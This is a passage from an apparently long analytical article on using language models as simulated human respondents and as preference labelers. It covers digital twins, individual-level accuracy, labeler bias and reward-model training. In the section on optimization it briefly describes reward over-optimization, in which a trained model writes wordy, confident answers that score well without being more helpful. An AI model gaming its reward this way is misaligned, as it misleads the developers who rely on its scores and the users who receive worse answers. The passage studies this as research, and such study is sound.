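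Varying the stand-in's answers does not solve the problem. If it picks A at random 60% of the time and B the rest, it reproduces the human distribution exactly, but its agreement with a randomly chosen person falls to 52% (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). It agrees with someone who always prefers the minority option 40% of the time, but by chance. To do better, it would need information about who prefers B and on which pairs.

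### Assumptions that would close the gap

If everyone had the same preferences, the average would describe each person. The 40% in the hurry experiment rules this out unless people answer partly at random, since people with identical preferences would otherwise all choose the same answer. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, found that 61.2% of the variance in people's departures from the average answer was stable when they answered the same questions about four weeks later, whereas differences due only to random answering would not persist.

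A weaker assumption is that people may differ but nobody moves in the opposite direction from the average. In the hurry experiment, this would mean that exactly 20 people switch to the short answer and none switch away. The experiment cannot confirm this assumption, but a subgroup that clearly moved the other way would refute it.

*Structured Payment in Pawnshop Borrowing* (2026) estimates how many borrowers would have lower costs if they had to repay on a set schedule. With no assumption about how each borrower's outcomes under the two kinds of loan are related, the estimate is at least 28%. The same data give about 90% if we assume that each borrower would keep the same rank in the distribution of outcomes under either kind of loan. Even the lower figure is more than double the share of borrowers who chose such a contract, so knowing that people would benefit from something doesn't establish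 that they would choose it.

Levels are easier to test, because the test requires human answers in only one condition. If researchers know that 40% of people choose the short answer without the note, and the model's 20-point effect is right, then 60% will choose it with the note. This would correct the majority label, but not the predictions for individuals. Researchers can't treat an accurate effect as evidence of an accurate level, because Li and Ji found that the accuracy of answers and the accuracy of effects were only weakly related across countries.

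Using personas also assumes that the description includes whatever makes people differ. Such information can help. Suppose half of the 100 people in the hurry experiment are students, and the number choosing the short answer rises from 5 to 45 among students but falls from 35 to 15 among the others. The totals are still 40 and 60, but now at least 20 people must have switched away from the short answer, whereas from the totals alone it was possible that nobody had.

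Kallus (2022) shows in *What's the Harm?* that recorded characteristics settle the matter completely only if people who share them would all give the same answer in at least one of the conditions. Personas seldom come close to meeting this requirement. Ahn and colleagues cite earlier work in which persona variables explained less than 10% of the variance in people's answers on many tasks.

The model also has to get the differences between groups right, and a correct average effect is little evidence that it does. In *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, Hoq and Weninger (2026) used three language models to simulate an experiment in which 522 people rated the accuracy of political headlines from 0 to 10, with or without an AI-generated credibility label. All three models reproduced the direction of the label's average effect. People rated headlines that favored their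 own side 0.50 points higher than those that favored the other side. This gap was 0.43 points for GPT-5.2, 0.18 for Gemma 2 and about zero for Llama 3.2.

Gemma and Llama were small models, so better models may close much of this particular gap. But even in GPT-5.2's answers, the label's effect hardly varied with political affiliation, while among people it varied modestly. That variation matters for predicting a group's response.

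### When the majority or the mean is enough

Many decisions, however, don't depend on any individual's preference. A developer who must set one default answer length for everyone may only need to know what most users prefer, not which users disagree. A campaign that has already decided to send one of two messages only needs to know which one raises support more, so an error in the level of support is harmless. It would be a mistake to reject a model for these jobs because it cannot predict individuals.

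The dispute over conjoint experiments led to much the same conclusion. According to Imai, both sides agree on what the average effect measures but disagree on whether it is the right quantity for studying elections. A party can use the average effect to estimate how a candidate's gender would change its expected vote share, but finding out whether most voters prefer a man or a woman requires a different measure.

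The reply still does not justify inferring a preference label from a reproduced effect. A developer who wants the majority's choice needs to know what share of people prefer an option, or at least whether that share is above 50%. The developer also has to decide whether to follow the majority or the mean strength of preference, since they can favor different options when a minority feels strongly.

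A majority rule that is reasonable for one decision may not be for the thousands of answers a reward model scores. Most users will get what they want fairly often if different people dissent each time, but if the same people always dissent, they get an assistant built entirely around other people's choices.

Kallus gives an example from product testing. Half of a website's users click on something under the old design, and half click under the new one. The change may have affected nobody, or it may have led half of the users to start clicking and the other half to stop. The difference doesn't matter to a company that only cares about the number of clicks, but it does matter to a public body that wants to know whom a policy would hurt.

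## How well models predict particular people

Finding out whom a policy would hurt, or which users always dissent from the majority, requires predicting how particular people would answer. Researchers attempt this with digital twins, simulated respondents that are each meant to answer as one real person would. Each twin's persona comes from that person's records, such as earlier survey answers or a long interview.

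Twins can look excellent as a group but predict individual people poorly. Ahn and colleagues distinguish between matching the average human answer to a question, matching the spread and shape of the answers around that average, and matching each person's own departure from the average. The last standard, called individual fidelity, is the only one that requires the right answer to go to the right person.

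### The parts of an answer

Suppose the residents of a town rate three proposals from 0 (strongly against) to 100 (strongly in favor). The ratings of one resident, Ana, split into four parts that add up to her answer:

| Proposal | Ana's rating | Item mean | Person signal | Person-by-item signal | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bike lane | 43 | 50 | +10 | −20 | +3 |
| New library | 92 | 80 | +10 | +5 | −3 |
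| Parking fee | 41 | 20 | +10 | +15 | −4 |

The item mean is the average human answer to the question. The person signal is Ana's stable tendency to give ratings that average 10 points higher than other residents' ratings. The person-by-item signal is the stable part of her answer to a particular question that the item mean and her general tendency don't explain. After subtracting her usual 10 points, Ana rates the bike lane lower than her neighbors do and the parking fee much higher. Noise is the part of her answer that would change if she answered again next month.

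Separating noise from the stable parts requires people who answer the same questions twice. One source is Twin-2K-500, a public dataset that Olivier Toubia and colleagues released for building digital twins. In four waves, 2,058 Americans answered more than 500 questions about their demographics, personality, cognitive abilities and economic preferences, and the last wave repeated 88 earlier questions. From 49 items with repeated answers, Ahn and colleagues estimated how much each part contributes to the variance in people's departures from the item means:

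- person-by-item signal: 54.8%
- person signal: 6.4%
- noise: 38.8%

No predictor can explain the noise, so the two stable parts of the variation set a retest ceiling of 61.2%. Almost nine tenths of the stable variation concerns particular questions, and the rest comes from some people giving higher answers in general. A broad persona can help predict someone's answer to a question only if something in it bears on that question.

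### High scores without individual information

With the noise left out, these are the ratings of Ana and two other residents:

| Resident | Bike lane | New library | Parking fee | Correlation with the item means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 40 | 95 | 45 | 0.82 |
| Ben | 70 | 70 | 10 | 0.87 |
| Carla | 40 | 75 | 5 | 1.00 |
| Item mean | 50 | 80 | 20 | |

A program that predicts each item's mean rating for everyone is wrong by about 13 points on average. The usual accuracy measure subtracts the average error from 100, so the program scores 87. Its predictions also correlate strongly with each resident's ratings, because all three residents prefer the library to the parking fee. But the predictions are the same for every resident, so they can't be used to identify Ana as the one who might accept the fee.

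Dahiya calls this kind of accuracy "the community's settled measure of individual-level fidelity", but grants that a model can score well on it even if its answers vary far too little. Ahn and colleagues reviewed 52 papers that used simulated respondents. Only six compared the predictions with each participant's answers to several questions, and all six reported an average error or rate of agreement. None reported the score for predicting each question's mean answer for every participant.

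Shuffling a model's predictions among people can reveal whether a score depends on who gets which prediction. Suppose a model predicts the library ratings perfectly, with 95 for Ana, 70 for Ben and 75 for Carla. If we give Ana's prediction to Ben, Ben's to Carla and Carla's to Ana, all three predictions are wrong, but the average is still 80 and the spread is the same, so every check on the group gives the same result. A score that barely changes after such a swap does not measure how well the model predicts individuals.

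Swapping predictions among people in the same experimental condition also leaves average treatment effects unchanged. These effects are differences between the conditions' averages, and the swap doesn't change those averages.

### Twins against the average

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science Advances* in 2026) is the largest test of digital twins on new questions. The researchers invited the Twin-2K-500 participants back for 19 new preregistered studies, and 1,784 took part. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as attitudes toward hiring algorithms and willingness to share a news article. For each participant, GPT-4.1 received the person's answers to the original questions (about 128,000 characters) and then answered the new ones. The researchers also tried shorter personas and random answers.

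| Persona | Accuracy (1 is perfect) | Average correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| All earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| Demographics only | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

An accuracy of 0.748 is only modestly better than the 0.629 that random answers score. Giving the model a person's answers to more than 500 questions, rather than 14 demographic facts, improved accuracy by only 0.002, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

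The correlations are a better guide to how well the twins predict individuals. For each outcome, Peng and colleagues checked whether people who gave higher answers also had twins that gave higher answers. A model that predicts the same answer for everyone gets no credit on this measure. The model without a persona scored slightly above zero because some participants saw different versions of a question. The full personas raised the correlation, but 0.197 is still weak. Ahn and colleagues cite two other studies of the same kind, one with a median correlation of 0.028 and the other with averages between 0.08 and 0.29.

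A longer persona can improve the correlation while leaving accuracy almost unchanged. Peng and colleagues give the example of two people who rate their lack of control at 2 and 4 out of 7. If demographic twins answer 3 for both, each is wrong by one point. If full twins answer 3 and 5, each is still wrong by one point, but the twins are in the right order. Such twins could help someone decide whom to contact first about a proposal, but they would be a poor guide to how many of those people support it.

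Ahn and colleagues then tested whether models predict a person's answer better than the item mean, which is the average answer other participants gave to the same question. They compared this baseline with released models on four datasets, including Argyle and colleagues' simulation of American voters and the experiments on which Kolluri and colleagues trained their models. The last column gives the share of the variance in people's departures from the item means that the model's predictions explain.

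| Dataset | Model | Model's accuracy | Item mean's accuracy | Departures explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues' new studies | GPT-4.1 | 75.8 | 76.9 | 4.4% |
| Twin-2K-500 | GPT-4.1-mini | 72.7 | 75.6 | 5.3% |
| US election survey, 2016 | GPT-3 | 75.3 | 76.6 | 10.8% |
| 40 experiments not used in training | Fine-tuned Qwen | 71.4 | 73.3 | 1.8% |

The item mean was more accurate than the models in all four datasets. It uses no information about the person, so the models' lower accuracy scores are not evidence that they capture how individuals differ. The item mean is not a practical alternative to a model, however, because calculating it requires asking people the question first.

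In the original Twin-2K-500 results, Toubia and colleagues reported that their twins were about 88% as accurate as people repeating their own answers. When Ahn and colleagues reconstructed that evaluation, the twins reached 89% of people's accuracy in repeating their answers, but the item mean reached 93%.

The models' predictions contained some information about individuals, but not much. When Ahn and colleagues reassigned the predictions in Peng and colleagues' studies to other participants 10,000 times, the share of variance explained fell from 4.44% to at most 0.036%. In Twin-2K-500, the only dataset with a measured ceiling, the model explained 5.3% of the variance out of a possible 61.2%. It recovered about a third of the person signal but only a tenth of the much larger person-by-item signal.

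### Longer personas and more training

Models predict particular people poorly partly because the personas don't contain enough relevant information. In Peng and colleagues' studies, GPT-4.1 with no persona explained 0.10% of people's departures from the item means. Demographics raised this to 2.19% and the full persona to 4.44%. Other models with the full persona, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, explained between 2.19% and 3.44%.

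The language models also fail to use some of the information they are given. Ahn and colleagues fitted an ordinary regression to the same personal records, training it on other participants' answers to the question being predicted. It explained 9.0% of the departures in the new studies and 15.4% in Twin-2K-500, two to three times as much as the language models. The comparison is uneven because the language models had no such answers to learn from. But even with this advantage, the regression reached only a quarter of the ceiling in Twin-2K-500. Peng and colleagues obtained a similar result with a more flexible machine-learning method, which still reached a correlation of less than 0.29 after training on 650 participants. Answers to hundreds of carefully designed questions about personality and cognition are apparently weak predictors of how someone will answer an unrelated question.

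On ten Twin-2K-500 questions about people's own support for policies, the model recovered about 13 of the roughly 56 percentage points of person-by-item signal. On 29 questions from other tasks, it recovered 0.4 of roughly 50 points. The difference more likely arises because some records bear directly on some questions, as a person's party does on many policies. The topic alone probably doesn't explain it, because Peng and colleagues found lower correlations for political outcomes than for others. Ahn and colleagues' comparison cannot show whether the personas lacked the information or the model failed to use it.

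Peng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1, meaning they trained it further on the participants' earlier answers. For a typical question, this raised the spread of the twins' answers from 63% of the human spread to 93%, so the twins differed from one another almost as much as people do. But the person-by-item signal the twins recovered fell from 4.3 percentage points to 1.7, so a developer who checked only the spread would have mistaken the result for a clear improvement. In Twin-2K-500, fine-tuning a smaller model reduced this signal from 5.7 points to 0.5.

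Most of the gain may disappear on new questions. Kolluri and colleagues trained models on social science experiments, and one version explained 7.6% of people's departures in the studies it had trained on but 0.7% in new ones. GPT-4o-mini, without that training, explained 1.8% in the new studies.

### Twins built from interviews

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) reports much more encouraging results. An AI interviewer spent about two hours with each of 1,052 Americans, asking them to tell the story of their lives and following up on their answers. The participants then took a personality test and the General Social Survey, which covers Americans' circumstances and attitudes, played five economic games for real money, and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the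 interview. The researchers built a twin of each participant by putting the interview transcript into a model's prompt.

The first version of this study, *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, reported that the twins reproduced people's survey answers 85% as accurately as the people themselves did two weeks later. The current version uses a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and reports how often each kind of prediction was the same as the person's answer:

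| Predictor | Same answer as the person |
|---|---|
| Random guess | 35% |
| Most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
| Twin with demographics only | 60.4% |
| Twin with interview | 69.4% |
| Twin with interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

Dividing by people's own consistency raises the scores of all these predictors. The interview twins would score 87% by that measure, but giving everyone the most common answer would score 75%. It is more informative to measure how much each twin closes the gap between giving everyone the most common answer and matching people's own consistency. The demographic twins close about a twentieth of that gap, the interview twins half, and the twins with both sources two thirds.

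This is strong evidence that a model can predict individuals' answers to some questions, and a two-hour interview with each person may not be necessary. With a random fifth of the transcript, the twins still gave the same answer as the person 67.1% of the time, keeping about three quarters of the full interview's advantage over demographics. Three of the study's authors co-founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of human behavior, although they designed the study and collected the data before founding it.

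The interviews did not help predict choices in the economic games, where participants decided how much money to give to a stranger, entrust to a partner or pay into a shared pot. None of the twins predicted these choices more closely than the average choice in each game did, while people's own choices two weeks later were clearly closer. This matters for forecasting what stakeholders would do when they have something to lose. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal the values people express without showing how people act on them when money is at stake.

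The study also shows that simulated effects can correlate highly with real ones even when the twins do not usefully predict individual survey answers. Alongside the interview twins, Park and colleagues built twins from a short paragraph that participants had written about themselves. These twins predicted the survey answers no better than always guessing the most common answer (59.7%). But across the five experiments, their simulated effect sizes correlated at 0.94 with the real ones, compared with 0.92 for the twins built from both interviews and survey answers. Both sets exaggerated the effects, typically by factors of 5.8 and 4.9 respectively. Five experiments are too few to tell which set simulated the effects better.

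### Two kinds of correlation

The results of Park and colleagues and Peng and colleagues appear to conflict partly because they use "correlation" for two different measures. Peng and colleagues calculate their correlation of 0.197 across people for one question. Park and colleagues calculate their main correlations across several answers from one person. For personality, they check whether a person and their twin score high on the same traits.

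In the town example, the second kind of correlation was between 0.82 and 1.00 for a program with no information about any resident. The first kind would have been undefined, because the program's predictions for a question never vary. Park and colleagues report both kinds for the same data:

| Task and predictor | Across one person's answers | Across people |
|---|---|---|
| Personality, interview twins | 0.83 | 0.56 |
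| Personality, same people two weeks later | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Economic games, demographic twins | 0.56 | 0.04 |
| Economic games, interview twins | 0.48 | 0.11 |
| Economic games, same people two weeks later | 0.90 | 0.44 |

In the games, which type of twin predicts better depends on the measure. Demographic twins do better across one person's answers, because that score mostly depends on predicting which games lead people to hand over more. Interview twins are slightly better at identifying which people hand over more than others.

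Peng and colleagues' data show the same pattern. Ahn and colleagues calculated the correlation across each person's answers and got an average of 0.35, well above 0.197, but the item mean scored 0.42.

Both correlations are valid, and which one to use depends on the question. Someone predicting which of five products a customer would like best needs to compare that customer's answers across the products, and should then check whether the twin does better than recommending the most popular product. Predicting which residents would oppose a parking fee requires comparing different people's answers.

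The difference between the two studies remains when both use the same kind of measure. On survey questions with ordered answers, Park and colleagues' twins reached a correlation across people of 0.57 with interviews and 0.64 with both sources, compared with 0.76 for people repeating their own answers. These are estimates of the correlation between underlying attitudes, which tend to be higher than ordinary correlations between answers on a short scale. Both twin figures are far above the average of 0.197 in Peng and colleagues' studies, although some outcomes there had much higher correlations, such as 0.56 for people's sense of lacking control.

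The newer model may account for some of the gap, but overlap between the persona and the questions probably matters more. The interviews covered family, work, politics and religion, as does the General Social Survey. Park and colleagues removed 27 survey questions that resembled interview questions, but the interviews still contained the answers to about one in ten of the remaining questions and enough information to infer the answers to about four in ten. For instance, a participant who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. By contrast, Peng and colleagues based their twins on long personality and cognitive tests, then tested them on questions about hiring algorithms and luxury goods.

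### Five distortions

Average scores do not show the direction of the twins' errors. Peng and colleagues identified five distortions in their twins, and Park and colleagues later looked for the same five in theirs. The right-hand column describes the twins with both interviews and survey answers.

| Distortion | Peng and colleagues | Park and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Insufficient individuation | Twins closer to the model without a persona than to their own person | Twins agreed with the person on 73% of answers and with the model without a persona on 64% |
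| Stereotyping | Twins closer to demographic twins than to their own person | Twins agreed with the person on 73% of answers and with demographic twins on 69% |
| Representation bias | Lower accuracy for people with less education or income | Smaller gaps than with demographic twins |
| Ideological biases | Too favorable to people and to technology | Almost no partisan lean, but still too favorable to people |
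| Hyper-rationality | Too many correct or strategic answers | No overall improvement in economic games |

Insufficient individuation means that the model's default answer outweighs the information about the person. In 154 of Peng and colleagues' 164 outcomes, the twins' answers varied less than people's. Stereotyping means that when the twins do move away from the default, they move mostly toward what the model would predict for anyone of the same age, sex, party and so on. Both distortions make the twins least useful for people who differ from others in the same groups, and predicting such people is the main reason to build a twin.

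Representation bias makes predictions less accurate for some groups than for others. In Peng and colleagues' study, the twins were less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or strong political views, and for those who attended religious services most or least often. A public body that used these twins would therefore tend to misjudge poorer and less educated residents more than others. Some of this gap may reflect inconsistency in people's own answers. In Park and colleagues' data, the twins were also least accurate for people without a high school degree and for households with incomes under $10,000. These groups were among the least consistent when they answered again two weeks later, so no predictor could have matched their answers as well as those of more consistent groups.

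The finding about political views is less stable. Park and colleagues, who counted exact matches, found that their interview twins were least accurate for moderates. Peng and colleagues measured closeness on a scale, which may favor people who choose answers near the middle. With richer personas, the gaps by education and income shrank to 2.7 and 2.6 percentage points, smaller than the gaps in people's own consistency, but the gap by religious attendance grew from 2.7 to 3.9 points.

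Ideological biases are harder to notice because each one looks like a plausible opinion. Peng and colleagues' twins were more likely than the people they represented to say that others are fair and trustworthy. They were also more accepting of hiring by algorithm and found targeted advertising less intrusive. A company that asked such twins whether customers would accept an AI product would get an answer biased in its favor. The twins were also less accurate on questions where one answer is more socially acceptable, apparently because they gave that answer too often.

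The twins were hyper-rational on questions with correct answers, such as those about fees and surcharges, where their answers reflected knowledge that the participants lacked. Richer personas did little to reduce the similar problem in economic games. In the shared-pot game, where keeping the money is the selfish choice, participants contributed 74% of their money, while Park and colleagues' best-informed twins contributed 56%. The model contributed 50% without a persona, so detailed information about each person moved the twins only slightly from the default.

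Intuition doesn't reliably catch these errors. Peng and colleagues asked 68 people, mostly academics and managers, to forecast the results of five of the experiments for participants and for twins. The actual effect fell within the uncertainty range around the group's average forecast in all five experiments for the participants, but in only two for the twins.

### A person's own earlier answers

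Defenders of digital twins can reply that most of these tests withhold the best evidence about a person. Ahn and colleagues' own analysis supports them. In Twin-2K-500, people's earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58% of the person-by-item signal, compared with about 10% for the model, which had not seen those answers. People are fairly predictable on particular questions, so a low score for one set of twins doesn't mean individual prediction is hopeless. Park and colleagues also found that interviews combined with answers to other survey questions predicted people better than interviews alone.

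This reply is correct, but it depends on having information that comes from the person and bears on the question. A model's record of reproducing average effects provides none of that information. If someone has already answered the same question, their old answer can serve as the prediction, so there is little need for a model. Twins are most valuable for questions that nobody has asked yet, and they cannot reach the 58% on those questions.

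Language models have an advantage over older methods in predicting a person's answer from their answers to related questions. Park and colleagues compared their twins with a conventional machine-learning method that used people's other survey answers and demographics to predict each question. The conventional method had to learn from about 840 other people's answers to a question to match the twins that had both interviews and survey answers, while the twins needed none. The advantage was smaller in Peng and colleagues' studies, where the twins' personas were less related to the questions. A similar method matched those twins on correlation after learning from about 180 people, and on accuracy after about 75.

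Two other studies suggest that the advantage can shrink quickly when the question is new or involves money. In *Interview-Informed Generative Agents for Product Discovery*, Wang and Siu (2026) interviewed office workers in depth about how they work, then had both the workers and their twins evaluate ideas for new AI products. They describe the twins as "distribution-calibrated but identity-imprecise", meaning that the twins' ratings looked right for the group as a whole but did not reproduce those of particular workers. Predictions shuffled among the workers would look similar. Of these tests, this one is the closest to judging an AI system's output, although rating a product idea differs from choosing between two answers.

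Choi, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Pay What LLM Wants*, tested the effect of earlier answers more directly. They gave three models 65 pieces of information about each of 522 Koreans in their thirties and had them predict what that person would pay for a concert and an exhibition with no fixed price. Depending on the model and the event, 4% to 22% of the predictions were exactly right. Adding the person's real answers to the preceding survey questions raised this to between 16% and 34%, so most predictions were still wrong. Some of the gain may be trivial, because the researchers asked for a price only if the person had already agreed to attend. An exact match is also a harsh standard for an open question about money, and newer models might do better.

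## Preference labels written by models

A model's label can be either a prediction of which answer people would prefer or a judgment of which answer better meets a written standard. The two look the same in a dataset, but a model's success at simulating people is evidence only for the accuracy of the predictions.

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) compares ways of training language models on feedback, using predicted human choices in place of human evaluators. The predictions come from a reward model built on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. The model scores two answers, and a formula turns the scores into the probability that a person would choose the first one. The software then chooses between the answers at random, picking the first with that probability. These labels are good if they favor each answer about as often as people would.

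A label produced by applying a standard is only as good as the standard. Lambert gives an example rubric for a museum curator's request for five obscure artifacts from different cultures. One rule requires exactly five artifacts. A model applies this rule by counting, and the developer can justify it because the curator asked for five.

Many rubrics mix the two kinds of label. The museum rubric also requires the answer to convey a sense of intrigue, which depends on how readers would react. Even a model that applies a standard perfectly can produce answers people don't want, so developers need to check the results with people. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) describes a small check of this kind, in which non-experts blindly compared answers from a model trained on written criteria for each prompt with answers from the original model. A majority of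 evaluators preferred the trained model's answer in 50.7% of comparisons and the original's in 8.7%, and the rest were ties.

In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026), people decided whether a person or an AI had written a text, with an explanation to help them. For AI-written texts, they were right 65.3% of the time when the explanation focused on wording typical of AI, but only 37.3% of the time when it focused on wording typical of people. When a language model chose which of two explanations was better for AI-written texts, 83.6% of its choices were of the kind that went with wrong decisions. A developer who trained on the model's labels without checking them against people's decisions could end up with fluent explanations that mislead readers.

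### From labels to scores

Most reward models rely on the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives every answer a score and assumes that the difference between two scores determines how often evaluators prefer one answer to the other:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If the scores are equal, the probability that an evaluator prefers A is 50%. It rises to 60% if A scores 0.4 higher and to 88% if A scores 2 higher. The difference in scores is the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds that an evaluator prefers A. Training adjusts the scores to make these probabilities fit the labels as closely as possible, so a reward model learns both which answer the labels favor and by how much.

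Suppose people prefer A with probability *p*, and a labeler reports their choices but flips each one at random with probability *e*. A label for A is then either a correct report of a choice for A or a flipped report of a choice for B:

(1 − *e*)*p* + *e*(1 − *p*) = (1 − 2*e*)*p* + *e*

If 70% of people prefer A and the labeler flips 20% of the choices, 62% of the labels favor A. A's lead over an even split shrinks from 20 points to 12, but A stays ahead at any flip rate below one half. The developer needs about three times as many labels to be equally confident that A is ahead, which may be worthwhile if each label is far cheaper than a human one.

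A consistent bias is more harmful because collecting more labels makes the developer more certain of the wrong conclusion. Suppose people prefer the shorter of two answers by 0.4 in log-odds, but the labeler's bias adds 0.8 in favor of the longer one. The labels then favor the longer answer by 0.4. With 10 labels, there is about a one-in-six chance that the shorter answer still gets the most labels. With 100 labels the chance is below 2%, and with 1,000 it is negligible.

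| Labeler | Labels for the shorter answer | Score difference the reward model learns |
|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 0.40 |
| 20% of choices flipped at random | 56% | 0.24 |
| 0.8 added for length | 40% | −0.40 |
| Always picks the majority's choice | 100% | grows without limit |

The last row matters because language models often give the same answer every time. A labeler that always picks the majority's choice ranks the options correctly but makes a mild preference look unanimous. No finite difference in scores corresponds to a 100% preference, so training keeps pushing the scores apart until something else stops it. Drawing each label at random from a predicted probability, as in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, avoids this problem if the probabilities are accurate.

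Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, cite earlier evidence that language models used as judges tend to favor longer answers, answers from models similar to themselves, and whichever answer comes first. Randomizing the order makes the order bias closer to random noise, but the other two biases remain because they depend on the answers themselves.

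An overall error rate doesn't distinguish random errors from biased ones. A labeler that disagrees with the human majority on 20% of pairs may err at random, or nearly all its errors may come from choosing an answer that is much longer. Then it could be wrong about most pairs with a large difference in length, and a reward model trained on its labels would learn to favor longer answers.

Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, compared the effects of random and consistent errors in training data. They trained a small program to predict preference scores from ten AI judges' ratings, then corrupted some of the scores it learned from. Random errors of up to 3 points on a 10-point scale did less damage than consistent shifts of up to 2 points. Squeezing the scores into the middle of the scale did the most damage. These results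 support the argument that consistent errors are more harmful than random ones, but the study provides little evidence about people because its "human" scores came from a language model playing 14 personas, including a child, a professor and a CEO.

### Optimization amplifies the error

When developers train the main model on the reward model's scores, they usually add a penalty for moving too far from where it started. In the ideal case, as Xia and colleagues set out, the trained model gives each answer with a probability proportional to its starting probability multiplied by e^(score/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. A weak penalty turns small differences in score into large differences in behavior. Here is what happens to two answers that were equally likely at the start if β is 0.1:

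| Labels for the favored answer | Score difference | How often the trained model gives it |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 53% | 0.12 | 77% |
| 60% | 0.40 | 98% |
| 70% | 0.85 | over 99.9% |

The length-biased labeler chose the longer answer 60% of the time, but a model trained on its labels would give the longer answer 98% of the time. A model trained on accurate labels would give the shorter answer 98% of the time, even though 40% of people prefer the longer one.

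The row for 53% comes from an example about human raters in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), which argues that the state raters are in while they work can push their labels in a consistent direction. Few dataset audits would detect a shift from 50% to 53%, but optimization could turn it into an obvious habit in the trained model. The paper also cites evidence from other kinds of machine learning that larger datasets don't reliably prevent this amplification.

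The table doesn't cover a problem that arises in real training, where the main model can write answers unlike any in the labeled pairs. If longer answers earn higher scores, for example, it can write answers longer than any the labeler compared. According to Lambert, over-optimization commonly produces wordy, confident answers that score well without being more helpful.

Lambert also describes an early experiment in which researchers split a set of preference labels in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They trained the main model against one of these reward models. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains in its score from that reward model no longer carried over to the other. This method can detect errors that differ between the halves, but not a bias shared by all the labels, because both reward models learn it. A developer with only AI labels would therefore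 see both scores rise while the answers got worse.

### How closely model labels match people's

Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Can LLMs Simulate Real Learner Evaluations of Educational Feedback?*, found something like the length bias in practice. They used data from 321 Japanese high school students who had answered biology questions and rated AI-written feedback on their answers. There were six types of feedback, including one that aimed to be comprehensive, one that gave concrete steps and one that offered praise. The researchers had six language models predict the 4,478 evaluations or samples of them.

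Without information about the students, GPT-5 reproduced the group's relative ratings of the different kinds of feedback moderately well, with a rank correlation of 0.64. But in 65 cases its average rating was at least a full point higher than the students' on the three-point scale, and it was never that much lower. Comprehensive feedback, one of the six types, accounted for 29 of these cases. Five of the six models erred in the same direction at least nine times out of ten, and the sixth did so in 61 of 68 cases. Apparently the models rated feedback higher for being complete, whereas the students often didn't find the extra information useful.

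Predictions for individual students were much weaker. For many models, the correlation between predicted and real ratings was around 0.1. Giving the models six of the student's own earlier evaluations raised the correlation in every case, to 0.479 at best. These correlations pool different students and different pieces of feedback, so they don't show how well a model could tell students apart.

In *PERSONAJUDGE*, He, Qi and colleagues (2026) studied how people choose between two chatbot answers, a somewhat different task from rating biology feedback. Thirty-two trained annotators compared pairs of answers in conversations from a public preference dataset released by Anthropic, judging some pairs on helpfulness and others on harmlessness. They could choose either answer or remain neutral, and they made 4,200 judgments in total. They then watched replays of their sessions and explained their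 reasoning aloud.

Four language models then predicted each annotator's judgments on new pairs, using up to eight of that person's earlier judgments as examples. Some prompts included the spoken explanations, and some included records of what the person had clicked on and for how long. The best setup overall used Claude 3.5 Sonnet with eight examples and the explanations.

| Predictor | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
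|---|---|---|
| Random choice among three options | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, no information about the annotator | 48.2% | 50.0% |
| Average of all 64 setups with the annotator's examples | 48.0% | 51.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, eight examples with explanations | 58.1% | 55.8% |

The gain of 9.9 points on harmlessness is substantial. Part of it comes from information about the particular person, because a person's own examples worked better on average than another annotator's, by 2.8 points for harmlessness and 4.4 for helpfulness. Records of clicks and viewing times usually made predictions worse. Explanations helped most but took annotators about five times as long to provide as the click records, which may be reasonable when each person provides only eight examples.

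Even so, the absolute accuracy is low. Annotators chose the neutral option in 43.9% of the harmlessness judgments, so a program that always answered "neutral" would have been nearly as accurate as the four models, which averaged 45.2% without personal information. He and colleagues' method also did not reliably beat a rule that always repeats each annotator's most common choice. That rule contains no information about which answer is better, so a labeler with the same accuracy may still be more useful, but its accuracy score is poor evidence of that.

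Annotators who often disagreed with the others were harder to predict. Their rate of disagreement correlated with the method's accuracy at −0.46 for harmlessness and −0.68 for helpfulness. When an annotator departed from the majority, which happened in about a fifth of cases, the method was right about 36% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing and zero for always following the majority. He and colleagues take this as evidence of real, though modest, information about individuals, but the margin over random guessing is small. Some of the dissenters may also have judged inconsistently rather than had distinctive preferences. The study can't separate these explanations because nobody judged the same pairs twice.

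All four models were old by the time the study appeared, and newer ones might do better. But the annotators' explanations made a consistent difference, while the choice among these four models made little. For labels that represent minority views, collecting a few well-explained judgments from the people concerned looks more promising than switching to a newer model.

### When simulated choices train a good predictor

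A developer may not need each simulated choice to be right if a program trained on many of them predicts people well. Shapira, Madmon and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Replace Economic Choice Prediction Labs?*, found that a program trained this way can do so. They used a game in which a computer-controlled travel agent sees seven reviews of a hotel and shows the player one. The player then decides whether to go, and scores by going to good hotels and avoiding bad ones. Over ten rounds, players can learn whether to trust the agent, which may be honest or may show the best review every time.

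The researchers had data on 210 people who had played the game in a mobile app. They also had five language models play it, using one-line personas such as an optimistic person or someone who cares about the hotel's location. They then trained a small neural network on either human or simulated choices and tested how well it predicted the choices of people who were not in its training data.

| Training data | Human choices predicted correctly |
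|---|---|
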